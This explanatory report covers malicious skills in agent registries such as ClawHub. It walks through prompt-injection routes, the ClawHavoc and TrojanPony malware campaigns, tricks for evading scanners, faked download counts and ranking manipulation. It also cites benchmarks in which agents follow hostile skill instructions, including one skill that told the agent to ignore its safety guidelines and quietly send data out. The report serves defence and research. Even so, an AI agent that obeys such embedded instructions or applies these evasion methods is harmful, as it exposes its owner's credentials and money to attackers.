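# Malicious shared skills in persistent AI agents: attacks, detection and community defence

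## How persistent agents load skills and shared texts

A persistent agent is an AI system that keeps running between requests. It has stored memory, credentials and tools, and it acts for its owner unprompted, for example by sorting the morning's email. It gains new abilities from skills, which are installable folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that other people publish in public catalogues called registries. The agent follows those instructions with its owner's permissions. A poisoned skill contains hostile instructions or code, or fetches them later, and an agent that uses one may give away passwords while appearing to do its job. Posts, rulebooks and creeds that many agents read carry a similar risk, even when nobody has installed anything new.

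### OpenClaw, ClawHub and Moltbook

Much of what researchers know about poisoned skills comes from OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, and it became Clawdbot in early January 2026. It became Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complained about the trademark, and OpenClaw three days later. OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It passes them to a language model, usually one that an outside company hosts. The model returns chat text and tool calls, which are structured requests to open a file, run a command or send a message. OpenClaw carries out the tool calls.

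A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after the project. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, changed installation, memory, skills, automations and security, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), so not all findings about the February 2026 software apply to the current release. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish retrospective on the first year, lists Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the firms that released personal agents after OpenClaw, and Xiaomi and LG built theirs directly on its code.

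ClawHub, formerly ClawdHub, is OpenClaw's public skill registry. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) reports that it held about 64,000 skills in May 2026, and puts skills.sh, another registry OpenClaw can install from, at 91,000. ClawHub's early growth also attracted a malware campaign called ClawHavoc.

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where the accounts belong to agents. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it that March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from roughly 185,000 active agents. On 1 October 2026 the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 had a verified link to a human owner, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). Exame also found that ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in its sample for June to September,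 compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the forum's first, viral phase. Joining begins when an owner tells an agent to read Moltbook's instruction file, so there is a person behind each account, and Exame notes that automated posting does not show that an agent chose its own subject. For these reasons, Moltbook is better evidence of what agents read than of what they would do without human direction.

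### What a skill contains

Anthropic introduced the skill format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and released it as an open standard on 18 December 2025. A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a short header of labelled fields and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. The header must include a name and a description. API Evangelist, a site that tracks such standards, lists licence, compatibility, metadata and permitted tools as optional fields. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

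A language model works from its context, the text it receives for a given reply. Context space is limited and costs money to fill, so an agent with fifty skills could not keep all their instructions loaded. Anthropic addressed this with staged loading, or "progressive disclosure". At startup, the agent receives only the name and description of each installed skill. It reads the body of SKILL.md when a task seems to call for that skill, and opens the other files only if the body points to them and the task needs them. In Anthropic's example, a PDF skill keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which Claude reads only when there is a form to fill in.

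An agent can run a skill's scripts without reading them. The PDF skill, for example, includes a program that extracts a document's form fields, and Claude can run it without loading either the program or the PDF into its context. This keeps a lot of text out of the context, but it also means that a skill's code can act on the owner's machine without the model ever having seen it.

### A weather skill, from search to forecast

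Take a harmless, imaginary skill that fetches weather forecasts, and an owner in Porto who wants one.

The owner or the agent first searches for a skill, before anything the skill's author wrote has run. If the owner browses ClawHub's website, nothing reaches the model. Registries also offer search to agents, and when an agent searches, the candidates' names and descriptions enter its context. Saha and colleagues imitated ClawHub's ranking by combining matching words, similarity of meaning and number of downloads, so a skill's wording affects who finds it.

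When the owner installs a skill, OpenClaw copies its folder into the agent's own workspace by default; an optional setting makes it available to every agent on the machine. ClawHub shows the skill's latest security scan before installation, according to *Skills*, a page in OpenClaw's manual. The model need not read any of the skill at this stage, but the installer runs under the owner's account. A skill's header can also list other programs that the skill depends on, and OpenClaw's Mac interface can fetch those through a package manager or by direct download. A checksum, which would confirm that the download is the expected file, is optional. A skill's author can therefore get further software onto the machine before anyone uses the skill.

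When a session starts, OpenClaw checks which skills can run on the machine. A skill that declares no requirements passes automatically unless the owner has disabled it. OpenClaw then writes the name, description and file location of each eligible skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the model's context. Each entry takes up about 97 characters, or some 24 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), plus the length of the three fields. The weather skill's description is therefore in the model's context whatever the conversation is about. If the list exceeds its size limit, OpenClaw shortens or drops descriptions. Since the October release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), the agent has also been able to search its installed skills. If the owner has configured a key for a paid weather service, OpenClaw places that key in the environment of its own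 process for the length of the run. Programs that the agent starts on the same machine can normally read it there.

When the owner asks whether to take an umbrella tomorrow, the model matches the question to the skill's description and reads SKILL.md. The whole body of the file enters its context, including directions on which service to query and how. The model generates a command, and OpenClaw runs it with the permissions of the owner's account unless the owner has set up a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code that is off by default in version 2.0. The service's reply, which neither the owner nor the skill's author wrote, also enters the context. If the skill includes a script to tidy the forecast, the agent can run that too, and only the script's output has to return to the model.

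Restricting which skills an agent can see can help limit the damage, but OpenClaw warns that such a list does not restrict the command shell. An agent with shell access can still run commands, so the owner has to constrain the shell separately.

### Identity files, memory and the scheduled check-in

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so any continuity an agent has comes from text that the surrounding software stores and sends again. OpenClaw keeps part of that text in identity and memory files in the agent's workspace. One of these, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's character. Goldberg's *The Mechanics Behind MoltBook* describes how OpenClaw loads this file in each session and quotes from it the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Other files hold working rules and facts about the owner.

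SOUL.md and similar files are ordinary text files, and an agent that can edit files can generally edit them. A hostile sentence on a web page matters only while the page stays in the agent's context, but the same sentence in SOUL.md is loaded in every later session until somebody deletes it. Canonical texts, which many agents read as authoritative, therefore deserve attention when they contain instructions to rewrite such files. One example is the scripture of the Church of Molt, a crustacean-themed religion from Moltbook's first weeks. Agents can store procedures as well as facts. OpenClaw's Skill Workshop feature lets an agent write and revise its own skills. Each change takes effect at once, but OpenClaw announces it and keeps the previous version so that the owner can undo it.

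A scheduled check-in makes the agent act without being asked, so the texts it loads matter even while its owner is asleep. In spring 2026 OpenClaw documented this as the "heartbeat". Every 30 minutes by default, the software gave the model a turn in its main conversation, with a checklist from a file named HEARTBEAT.md. According to OpenClaw Playbook's *OpenClaw Heartbeats*, an unofficial guide, those turns also reloaded the identity files and working rules unless the owner chose a lighter setting. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how the current version replaces the checklist file with ordinary scheduled jobs. First-time setup creates one, the "Proactive check", which still runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider supplies another interval. Each job has private notes that go into the model's context on every run, and the agent can update them.

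Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, can also repeat an instruction at a set interval. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that the instruction arrives as a plain user message. The model therefore gets the same kind of message whether a person typed it or a timer triggered it. Anthropic's persistent agent, Claude Duet, checks its owner's connected accounts every few hours but needs approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes a file, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*.

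Moltbook's original skill used the timer by telling agents to fetch an instruction file from Moltbook's server and follow it if four hours had passed since their last visit. Exame reports that Moltbook now recommends a visit every 30 minutes. Goldberg, whose employer Knostic sells security software for agents, concludes that whoever controls the address controls the agent. This is slightly too strong because, as he acknowledges, agents do not follow prompts with complete reliability. But with hundreds of thousands of agents on a timer, an attacker who took over the server would need only a small fraction of them to comply.

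### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions into the user's input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in something the model reads while it works, such as a web page, document or email, without having to contact the agent. Persistent agents are exposed mainly to the indirect kind. In the worst case, an agent can reach private data, reads untrusted content and can act on the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", a phrase Goldberg applies to OpenClaw.

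The weakness lies in how models receive text. Lin and Yu (2026), in *PhantomSkill*, write an agent's behaviour as

$$\tau = \mathrm{Exec}_E\big(L(H,\, D_0(\mathcal{S}),\, C,\, U)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the language model and $H$ the standing instructions from the surrounding software. $D_0(\mathcal{S})$ is the set of names and descriptions of the installed skills, $C$ is the project and its surroundings, and $U$ is the user's request. $\mathrm{Exec}_E$ carries out the tool calls that the model generates, and $\tau$ is the resulting record of files read and commands run. The notation separates the four inputs to $L$, but the model receives them as one long sequence of tokens. The body of a skill, the output of a script and the text of a web page join that sequence as the agent works.

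Databases once had a similar problem, when a customer could type a command into the name field and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the program's command and the customer's text through separate channels, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no second channel. Software can label text as coming from the user or from a tool, and developers train models to take the labels into account. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and models have only a learned tendency to follow them. That tendency holds most of the time, but it may not be reliable enough for an agent with someone's bank login.

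The habit has become fairly strong in some models. When Lin and Yu put plainly malicious instructions into SKILL.md files, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never carried out the attack, and in 42.1% of trials it warned, refused or asked for confirmation. This result is encouraging, but it covers only crude attacks on one model. The payloads were recognisable by their content alone, so the result does not show that the model can tell instructions from data.

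### How a skill differs from a software package

Skills carry some of the same risks as the strangers' code that programmers have installed from registries for decades. Both skills and packages can contain malware or come with installation steps that download it. For Saha and colleagues, the difference is that an agent acts on a skill's SKILL.md file, which they call "operational text". The file looks like an ordinary package's README, but a README explains the package to people, and the computer ignores it when it runs the program.

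The instruction "when the report is finished, copy it to the shared drive" has no effect in a README until a person decides to follow it, but in SKILL.md it makes the agent copy the report. This could be a convenience or a theft, depending on who owns the drive, and there may be no suspicious code to find. The outcome can also vary with the model, the owner's other files and the current task, whereas a conventional program usually does the same thing each time it is given the same input.

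This makes it hard to apply the standard advice on indirect prompt injection to skills. Under that advice, a model should treat whatever it reads during a task as information and follow instructions only from its user. A model that treated SKILL.md that way would be safe from it but couldn't use the skill, because the agent is meant to follow the skill's instructions. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not solve the problem, since the owner added the poisoned skill's text as instructions.

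An agent's owner can read a skill written in prose, which is an advantage over compiled code. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources, or else reading every bundled file first, with particular attention to dependencies, scripts and anything that connects to an outside network. This might take five minutes for a weather skill, but it helps less with text that the skill downloads after installation.

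### Where hostile text or code can enter

| Entry point | Who controls it | When it reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The skill's publisher | In search results, then usually at the start of every session |
| Instruction body | The skill's publisher | When a task seems to call for the skill |
| Bundled code | The skill's publisher | When the agent runs it, possibly without reading it |
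| Remote content | Whoever runs the website or service, or has broken into it | During a task, or whenever a skill fetches it |
| Stored memory | The owner, the agent, and any program that can edit the files | At the start of later sessions and in scheduled runs |
| Other agents' posts | Any account on the forum | When the agent visits, often on a timer |

An attacker can chain skills and shared texts together. A post on Moltbook might recommend a skill whose instruction body sends the agent to a web page, and the page might contain a line that the agent copies into SOUL.md.

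## Malware delivered through installation steps and bundled scripts

In the first large wave of poisoned skills, attackers wrote installation instructions that called for an extra program, which was malware. Researchers had already shown that attacks through skills were possible in theory. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats on ClawHub and skills.sh, credits the research group OpenSourceMalware with documenting the first real-world example in February 2026.

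### ClawHavoc

*ClawHavoc*, a report from the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, traces the first malicious skill on ClawHub to 27 January 2026, the day Clawdbot was renamed Moltbot. Three more appeared over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account, hightower6eu. The security company Koi disclosed the attack on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. A day later, VirusTotal, Google's service for checking files with many antivirus programs at once, reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills in *From Automation to Infection* (2026).

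By 5 February Antiy had traced 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 90% of them. Antiy had not worked out how the accounts were related, so there may have been a dozen operators or only one or two. New accounts were easy to set up, since ClawHub let anyone publish whose account on the code-hosting site GitHub was at least a week old, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026).

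Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent, Alex, went through all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and identified 341 as malicious. Alex had been installing skills from the registry for its research work. Koi published the findings as a first-person account by Alex, in which the agent raises the concern and Yomtov agrees to look into it. That account may be accurate, but Koi sells protection against malicious skills and had a reason to tell the story well. Yomtov checked every finding, so the count doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

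### The false prerequisite

The attackers typically presented a ClawHavoc skill as a tool for tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos. Its documentation was long and looked professional. Antiy found files of 500 to 700 lines and suspects the attackers generated them with AI. Under a heading such as "Prerequisites", the attackers claimed the skill would not work until the user installed a helper program.

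On Windows, the helper was a compressed, password-protected archive on GitHub, with the password printed next to the link. The password stopped automated scanners from looking inside. The archive contained a trojan, malware disguised as useful software, which recorded keystrokes and collected credentials.

The attackers sent Mac users to a text-sharing site to copy a command and paste it into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program. The command displayed a plausible setup address while it decoded a hidden instruction and contacted the attackers' server. The server returned a second script that downloaded the malware, removed the marks that macOS attaches to downloaded files, and ran the malware.

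Koi identified the Mac malware as Atomic macOS Stealer, or AMOS, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It displays a fake prompt for the computer's password. It then collects saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, personal files, the SSH keys that programmers use to log in to other computers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. It packs everything into an archive and sends it to the attackers. AMOS was already well known, but only 26 of 65 antivirus engines on VirusTotal recognised the copy that Antiy examined.

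Macs made good targets because some people had bought Mac Minis to run OpenClaw around the clock, as The Hacker News noted. Such a machine may hold the credentials for its owner's email, calendar and paid AI services.

Many of the malicious skills posed as tools for handling money. Koi counted 111 skills posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities, 51 as finance and social media tools, and 34 as trading bots for Polymarket, a prediction market. Another 17 offered to connect the agent to Gmail, Google Drive and similar services. (Koi's category totals add up to 345, slightly more than its 341 skills, so a few skills probably appear twice.) A further 29 had names such as "clawhubb", which an owner might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's command-line tool. The security company Snyk also reported a skill that posed as the registry's own tool. This disguise could attract more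 people than a wallet tracker, which only appeals to people with wallets, because anyone who uses the registry might have a reason to install its tool.

Koi describes a person following these steps. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, which now sells Koi's software, describes the same false prerequisites as instructions to the agent. Both descriptions can be true of the same text, since an agent with shell access can run a setup command while its owner is away. Lin and Yu's trials with GPT-5.5 suggest that some newer models would refuse such a crude command, but OpenClaw's owners choose their own models, and many will have chosen cheaper ones.

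Antiy classes the trick as a form of ClickFix, a fraud that spread from 2024 in which attackers persuade people to run a harmful command themselves. It thinks technically skilled users were especially exposed because they install helper programs for AI tools every week, though they would hesitate over an email attachment. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reports that Jason Meller of the password-manager company 1Password found the same method in a very popular skill called "Twitter". The skill's required dependency led, through several downloads, to a password stealer for Macs.

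### Malware inside the skill's own code

Koi attributed 335 of its 341 skills to ClawHavoc. Three of the others offered a fake authentication tool and, on Macs, fetched their malware from the same server as ClawHavoc. Antiy dates two of them to 28 and 29 January, before the mass upload, so they may have been a trial run by the same people.

Two more skills contained a working program for searching Polymarket. About 180 lines into the code, the attacker had added a line that opened a reverse shell, an outgoing connection that lets someone else run commands on the victim's computer. The line ran whenever the user searched for a market. These skills had no false prerequisite, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have found nothing wrong. An agent that ran the script without reading it would also have missed the added line. The last of the six, a weather tool, copied the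 agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

The TrojanPony campaign targeted users of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code with malware bundled into copies of popular skills and plug-ins. The attackers added words such as "improved" to the names and left the original functions working. The security company AIR Security disclosed the campaign on 27 November 2026 and traced it back to July. According to ID.nl's Dutch report *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, the skill launches a genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, and Windows loads with it a doctored library file that the attackers have placed beside it. The malware then exempts itself from Microsoft's antivirus program and installs a password stealer called MopsStealer.

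AIR Security had found 487 affected repositories (online project folders) by 26 November. According to IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*, a Chinese report, 413 of these were surviving forks of malicious skills. A fork is a copy of somebody else's repository, so this figure shows how widely the files had spread but gives little indication of how many skills the attackers wrote. One of the malicious skills was still listed on skills.sh at the time and had passed three separate security scans.

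### Jobs that survive the skill's removal

Deleting a skill's folder does not undo what its installer has done. Unit 42 reports that some skills from the early wave posed as automatic updaters and registered a cron job, a command that the operating system runs on a schedule. The job maintained the connection to the attackers' server after the owner had removed the skill. An updater is a good disguise for this because owners expect it to run on a schedule. Koi counted 28 skills with this disguise, but Unit 42 does not say how many of them created a cron job.

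TrojanPony's malware creates scheduled tasks on Windows for the same purpose and runs under the name of a Windows component. AIR Security therefore advises anyone who has run an infected skill to reinstall the operating system and change important passwords from a clean device. This advice is sound because the attackers will still have the passwords even after a registry deletes the skill from its catalogue and OpenClaw deletes it from the agent's workspace.

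### Five skills that ClawHub had not blocked

After the February disclosures, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and a checker called ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the registry from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that remained available. OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported the five skills.

Two of the five, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the charting service TradingView. They used the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with a new server and a different password stealer. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and returned no verdict on the other. This is a poor result for the registry, because more than 300 skills had used the same trick in February and Koi had published a full description of it.

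A third skill, omnicogg, delivered AMOS through the original ClawHavoc server. Its author placed the malicious command at the start of a README file, then added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters because many scanners skip very large files. JFrog, another security company, exposed the skill in March, but owners could still download it in mid-May.

The other two skills contained no malware in the usual sense. One, money-radar, advised people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from a website and use the links in it. These links earned the publisher commission, while the owner got what looked like impartial advice. In the other, letssendit, agents pooled cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator bought at the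 lowest price before the agents received any tokens, and could then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 regards this as fraud.

These five skills got past the scanners, but Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined to find them, so they can't be used to estimate the scanners' failure rate.

### How many skills are malicious?

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about 0.2% to 18.5%. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, reported the low figure, confirming 157 malicious skills from 98,380 registry entries by running them. The high figure comes from VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), published in October, which classed 6,637 of 35,878 skills submitted to the service as malicious. On 10 November, Pogorelec (2026), in *Over 575 malicious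 OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, reported a newer count from the security company Acronis, without a total or percentage.

| Who counted | When (2026) | Malicious | Out of | Share | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 11.9% | Malicious skills in the whole registry, each checked by a researcher; 335 from ClawHavoc |
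| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Early February | – | The skills it analysed | About 17% | Skills with malicious payloads |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | ClawHub's whole upload history | – | Malicious packages, including those already removed |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | About 7.7% | Running total from the continued audit |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | 157 | 98,380 registry entries | 0.16% | Malicious behaviour confirmed by running the skill |
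| VirusTotal | October | 6,637 | 35,878 submitted skills | 18.5% | Malicious code or malicious plain-language instructions |
| Acronis, cited by Pogorelec | November | Over 575 | – | – | OpenClaw skills that delivered malware |

Much of the variation in these rates comes from ClawHavoc. Without its 335 skills, Koi's first audit would have found six malicious skills, or about 0.2% of the registry. That is close to the rate Liu and colleagues found across a far larger collection. The match may be partly luck, but it shows how much one campaign can change the rate. Koi and Bitdefender counted within days of a bulk upload, when one account could add hundreds of nearly identical skills in a day, so their percentages are poor indicators of the number of attackers or of the share of malicious skills on ClawHub in an ordinary week.

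Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled between its two audits in the first half of February, but their share of the registry fell from 11.9% to 7.7% because the registry nearly quadrupled in size.

Antiy's total is more than three times Koi's and dates from only four days later, but Antiy searched the registry's history and included packages that ClawHub had already taken down. Most of the 1,184 packages it counted were no longer among the 3,498 skills online when it published, so dividing the first number by the second, which gives 34%, does not show what share of the available skills was malicious. The two companies may also have counted different things. Antiy's figure for 31 January alone, 386, exceeds Koi's total for the entire registry the next day. ClawHub may have removed some by then, or Antiy may have counted several versions of one skill separately.

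Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved when they ran it. This test produces few false positives, but it can miss a skill whose server has gone offline, or one that acts only when a particular file or wallet is present. A scanner that reads a skill's files can catch those cases, but it sometimes flags a skill that would never have done harm.

VirusTotal's definition is broader still. Of the skills it classed as malicious, 62% contained no malicious code, only written instructions telling the agent to do something harmful. The other 38% make up roughly 7% of the sample, a fairer figure to compare with the early malware counts. The sample also consists of whatever people and registries submitted, and people tend to submit files that worry them. ClawHub submits skills automatically, which should lower the rate, but the sample's 35,878 skills are well short of the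 64,000 that ClawHub alone held in May.

Koi's 12% is the best estimate of the share of malicious skills on ClawHub at the start of February 2026, because it covers the whole registry and a person checked the findings. An owner's chance of installing a hostile skill also depends on which skills people install, and a registry can hold hundreds of poisoned copies that almost nobody opens. VirusTotal's 18.5% therefore does not mean that the next skill an owner installs today has a one-in-five chance of being hostile.

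The mix of attacks seems to have shifted too. Ox Security examined 542,207 software components, including agent skills, between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 26% of the skills it flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool's description), and 44% directed the agent to send data out. None ran code automatically on installation. ClawHavoc's skills probably wouldn't have counted as doing so either, because their false prerequisites did nothing until a person or an agent carried them out. The absence of such skills is therefore weak evidence that the ClawHavoc method has died out, and what Unit 42 found in May suggests that it hasn't.

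### Malicious skills and careless ones

A malicious skill is one whose author means to harm the user or to profit by deceiving them. A merely insecure skill comes from an author who made mistakes, such as letting it write a password to a log file or download a library without checking that it is the right one. Such a mistake could still cost the owner money if an attacker exploits it. An honest author can fix an insecure skill, but a registry should remove a malicious one and check everything else its publisher has uploaded.

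Some alarming percentages combine vulnerable and malicious skills. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, cites NVIDIA research that found vulnerabilities in a quarter of the skills and likely malicious intent in one in twenty. These figures are second-hand, but they show how much the two categories can differ in size. Calling all the vulnerable skills dangerous would be defensible, but calling them all malicious would overstate NVIDIA's figure by a factor of five.

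It is hard to tell from a skill's files alone whether its author meant harm. ESET's *security in ai agent platforms* describes a group of "debugging helper" skills that tried to open reverse shells to machines on the local network. The same skills also downloaded scripts that led to a hidden cryptocurrency miner and the theft of SSH keys, which is difficult to explain as testing, although the reverse shells alone looked like a lab test. ESET found that malicious intent sometimes appeared only two, three or more steps after the original skill, so a reviewer who stopped at the first download could have misclassified these skills.

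Some skills classed as malicious are also doubtful cases. VirusTotal's 6,637 include one whose data-theft command is only a placeholder and another that makes the agent open the calculator, a traditional harmless way to demonstrate an attack. Researchers may have written them, but both were installable, and anyone could replace the harmless part. The publisher of money-radar might consider it ordinary affiliate marketing. The argument for calling it malicious is that the agent's owner had asked for advice and did not know that somebody else was choosing the links.

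Unit 42 suggests comparing a skill's network connections with its documentation. A weather skill would be expected to contact a weather service. If it also contacts an address that the author never mentioned, the owner has good reason to remove it, whether the omission was deliberate or accidental.

### Downloads and victims

There is no reliable count of people who lost money or data to a malicious skill. Download counts are the closest substitute, but they are a poor measure of harm. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still accessible on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads for a later family of cloned skills that became malicious, though its headline roughly equates downloads with victims.

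The number of downloads can differ enormously from the number of victims. Researchers download malicious skills to study them, scanners fetch copies, and one owner may install the same skill on several machines. In the ClawHavoc attack, infection also required somebody to carry out the false prerequisite on an operating system for which the attackers had supplied malware. Attackers can fake popularity, too. Five of the TrojanPony repositories had collected 2,482 stars, GitHub's version of a "like", and IT之家 reports that the researchers suspected the count had been artificially inflated.

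Victims may not know that they are victims, because a password stealer runs quietly. A person whose cryptocurrency disappears in April may never connect the loss with a YouTube skill they tried in February. Koi and Unit 42 describe in detail what the malware could take, but neither identifies a victim or estimates the losses.

TrojanPony had at least one identifiable victim. ID.nl reports that the attackers had stolen a legitimate developer's access token, which works like a password, and that 20 of that developer's repositories contained the malware. It is unclear whether the attackers got the token through a poisoned skill or in some other way.

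## Hostile instructions and misleading descriptions in the skill text

An attacker does not need malware if the agent already has the permissions the attack requires. For example, if an agent can open its owner's files and send email, an attacker can steal a tax return just by adding a sentence to SKILL.md that asks for it. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) classes this as an instruction-level attack. The agent does the harm by following instructions, so antivirus software has no malicious program to find. The file access and the email come from tools the agent uses routinely.

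A skill's wording can also help the attacker before any agent follows its instructions, because it affects where the skill appears in search results and whether an agent picks it over a similar one.

### Raising a skill in the search results

Registries commonly rank skills with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The registry compares the list for a search query, $e_q$, with the list for a skill, $e_s$, usually by their cosine similarity:

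$$R(q,s) = \frac{e_q \cdot e_s}{\lVert e_q \rVert \, \lVert e_s \rVert}$$

A skill appears higher in search results when an embedding model scores its text as closer to the query. Saha and colleagues tried to raise this score only by adding text to the end of SKILL.md. They took 100 real skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts. For each skill they built a string of 20 tokens, about 1% of the length of an average SKILL.md. A small language model suggested possible next words, and the researchers kept those that brought the file closest to a query such as "travel". This method needs only the scores that the embedding model returns. The resulting strings can be nonsensical. One travel skill ended in a jumble of words about translation, quizzes and flags, which a person would probably find odd if they read that far.

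When an OpenAI embedding model scored the skills, the altered copy outscored the original in 86% of cases, and its score was 16% higher on average. Ranked against the 20 leading skills in its category, the copy reached the top ten 80% of the time and the top three 56% of the time, compared with 48% and 14% for a skill placed at random.

The attack was much weaker when the researchers built the string for one embedding model and used it against another. Strings built by the same method for two other models put the skill in OpenAI's top ten only about half the time, which is close to chance. Strings built with full access to those models' inner workings did so 60% to 62% of the time. An attacker would do best to find out which model a registry uses and test against that one.

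ClawHub also takes popularity into account. Saha and colleagues ran their own version of its ranking, in which a skill's score for a query is

$$S(s,q) = S_{\mathrm{lex}}(s,q) + S_{\mathrm{vec}}(s,q) + 0.08\,\log(1+\mathrm{downloads}(s))$$

Here $S_{\mathrm{lex}}$ measures matching words and $S_{\mathrm{vec}}$ measures similarity of meaning. With 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, an altered skill beat the unaltered baseline in 74% of cases. A new skill with no downloads won 94% of its comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, apparently because its competitors had started to gain downloads. The formula makes this plausible. If the logarithm is natural, a skill's first ten downloads add 0.19 to its score, while a 16% gain in a similarity that cannot exceed 1 adds less than 0.15. A few downloads can therefore raise the score more than a carefully built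 string can, and downloads are easier to fake.

### O'Reilly's 4,000 downloads

In late January 2026, days before the ClawHavoc upload, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, showed how easy such an attack was. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" on the registry, then still named ClawdHub. It was advertised as helping people make decisions like Elon Musk. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the skill displayed a harmless message telling users they had been hacked.

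O'Reilly then wrote a script that repeatedly requested the download. He told The Stack that the registry did not limit requests or check whether they came from the same person. The counter passed 4,000, the skill became the most downloaded on the site, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment. This shows that anyone could fake the download count. How many people the fake count persuaded is less clear, because neither outlet gives the number of real downloads and some people might have installed a skill with that name anyway.

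Chang, Narajala and Habler, security researchers at Cisco, tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw and described it as functionally malware. Their scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical. The skill instructed the agent to run a command that sent data to the skill author's server without telling the user, and it tried to make the agent ignore its safety guidelines and act without asking. They noted that somebody had inflated the skill to first place in the registry. They call it a third-party skill and do not mention O'Reilly, but it was almost certainly his, because the name, the registry and the faked first place all match.

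The two accounts of what the skill did are harder to reconcile. O'Reilly describes a harmless message, while Cisco found that data left the machine. Both could be right if the skill sent him a signal each time it ran, which would also explain how he knew about the seven countries. Neither account specifies what data was sent. Cisco's test is still good evidence that OpenClaw would follow such instructions at the time. It does not show that a criminal had got a skill to the top of the registry, although Cisco's post, which also announced its new skill scanner, can easily give that impression.

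### Winning the agent's choice

Saha and colleagues tested whether one sentence in a skill's description could influence which skill an agent picks from a registry's search results. They made four altered versions of each of their 100 skills. One exaggerated what the skill could do, another told the agent to use it, a third presented it as actively maintained and a fourth as trustworthy and secure. An agent built on Hermes then received a user's request and chose between the original and one altered version, both of which worked identically. With five requests for each pair, this came to 2,000 trials per model.

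The four models chose the altered version in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B chose it more than 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 also chose it more than half the time. Exaggerating the skill's abilities and giving direct commands worked best.

The preference was understandable, because both versions did the job equally well and a person comparing two otherwise identical labels might also take the one that promises more. But the agent trusted the publisher's promise to keep updating the skill, which it could not confirm even by opening both skills before deciding. The test also offered only two nearly identical candidates, and one boastful sentence will probably count for less in a real search, where candidates differ in many ways.

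### Following hostile instructions

Once an agent has chosen a skill and opened SKILL.md, the attacker needs the agent to follow the hostile instructions in it. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do so. It adds hostile instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills, for work such as document editing, machine learning, payments and healthcare, and gives agents ordinary tasks that call for those skills. The benchmark has 202 combinations of instruction and task. Data theft is the most common aim, followed by biasing the agent's output and installing backdoors.

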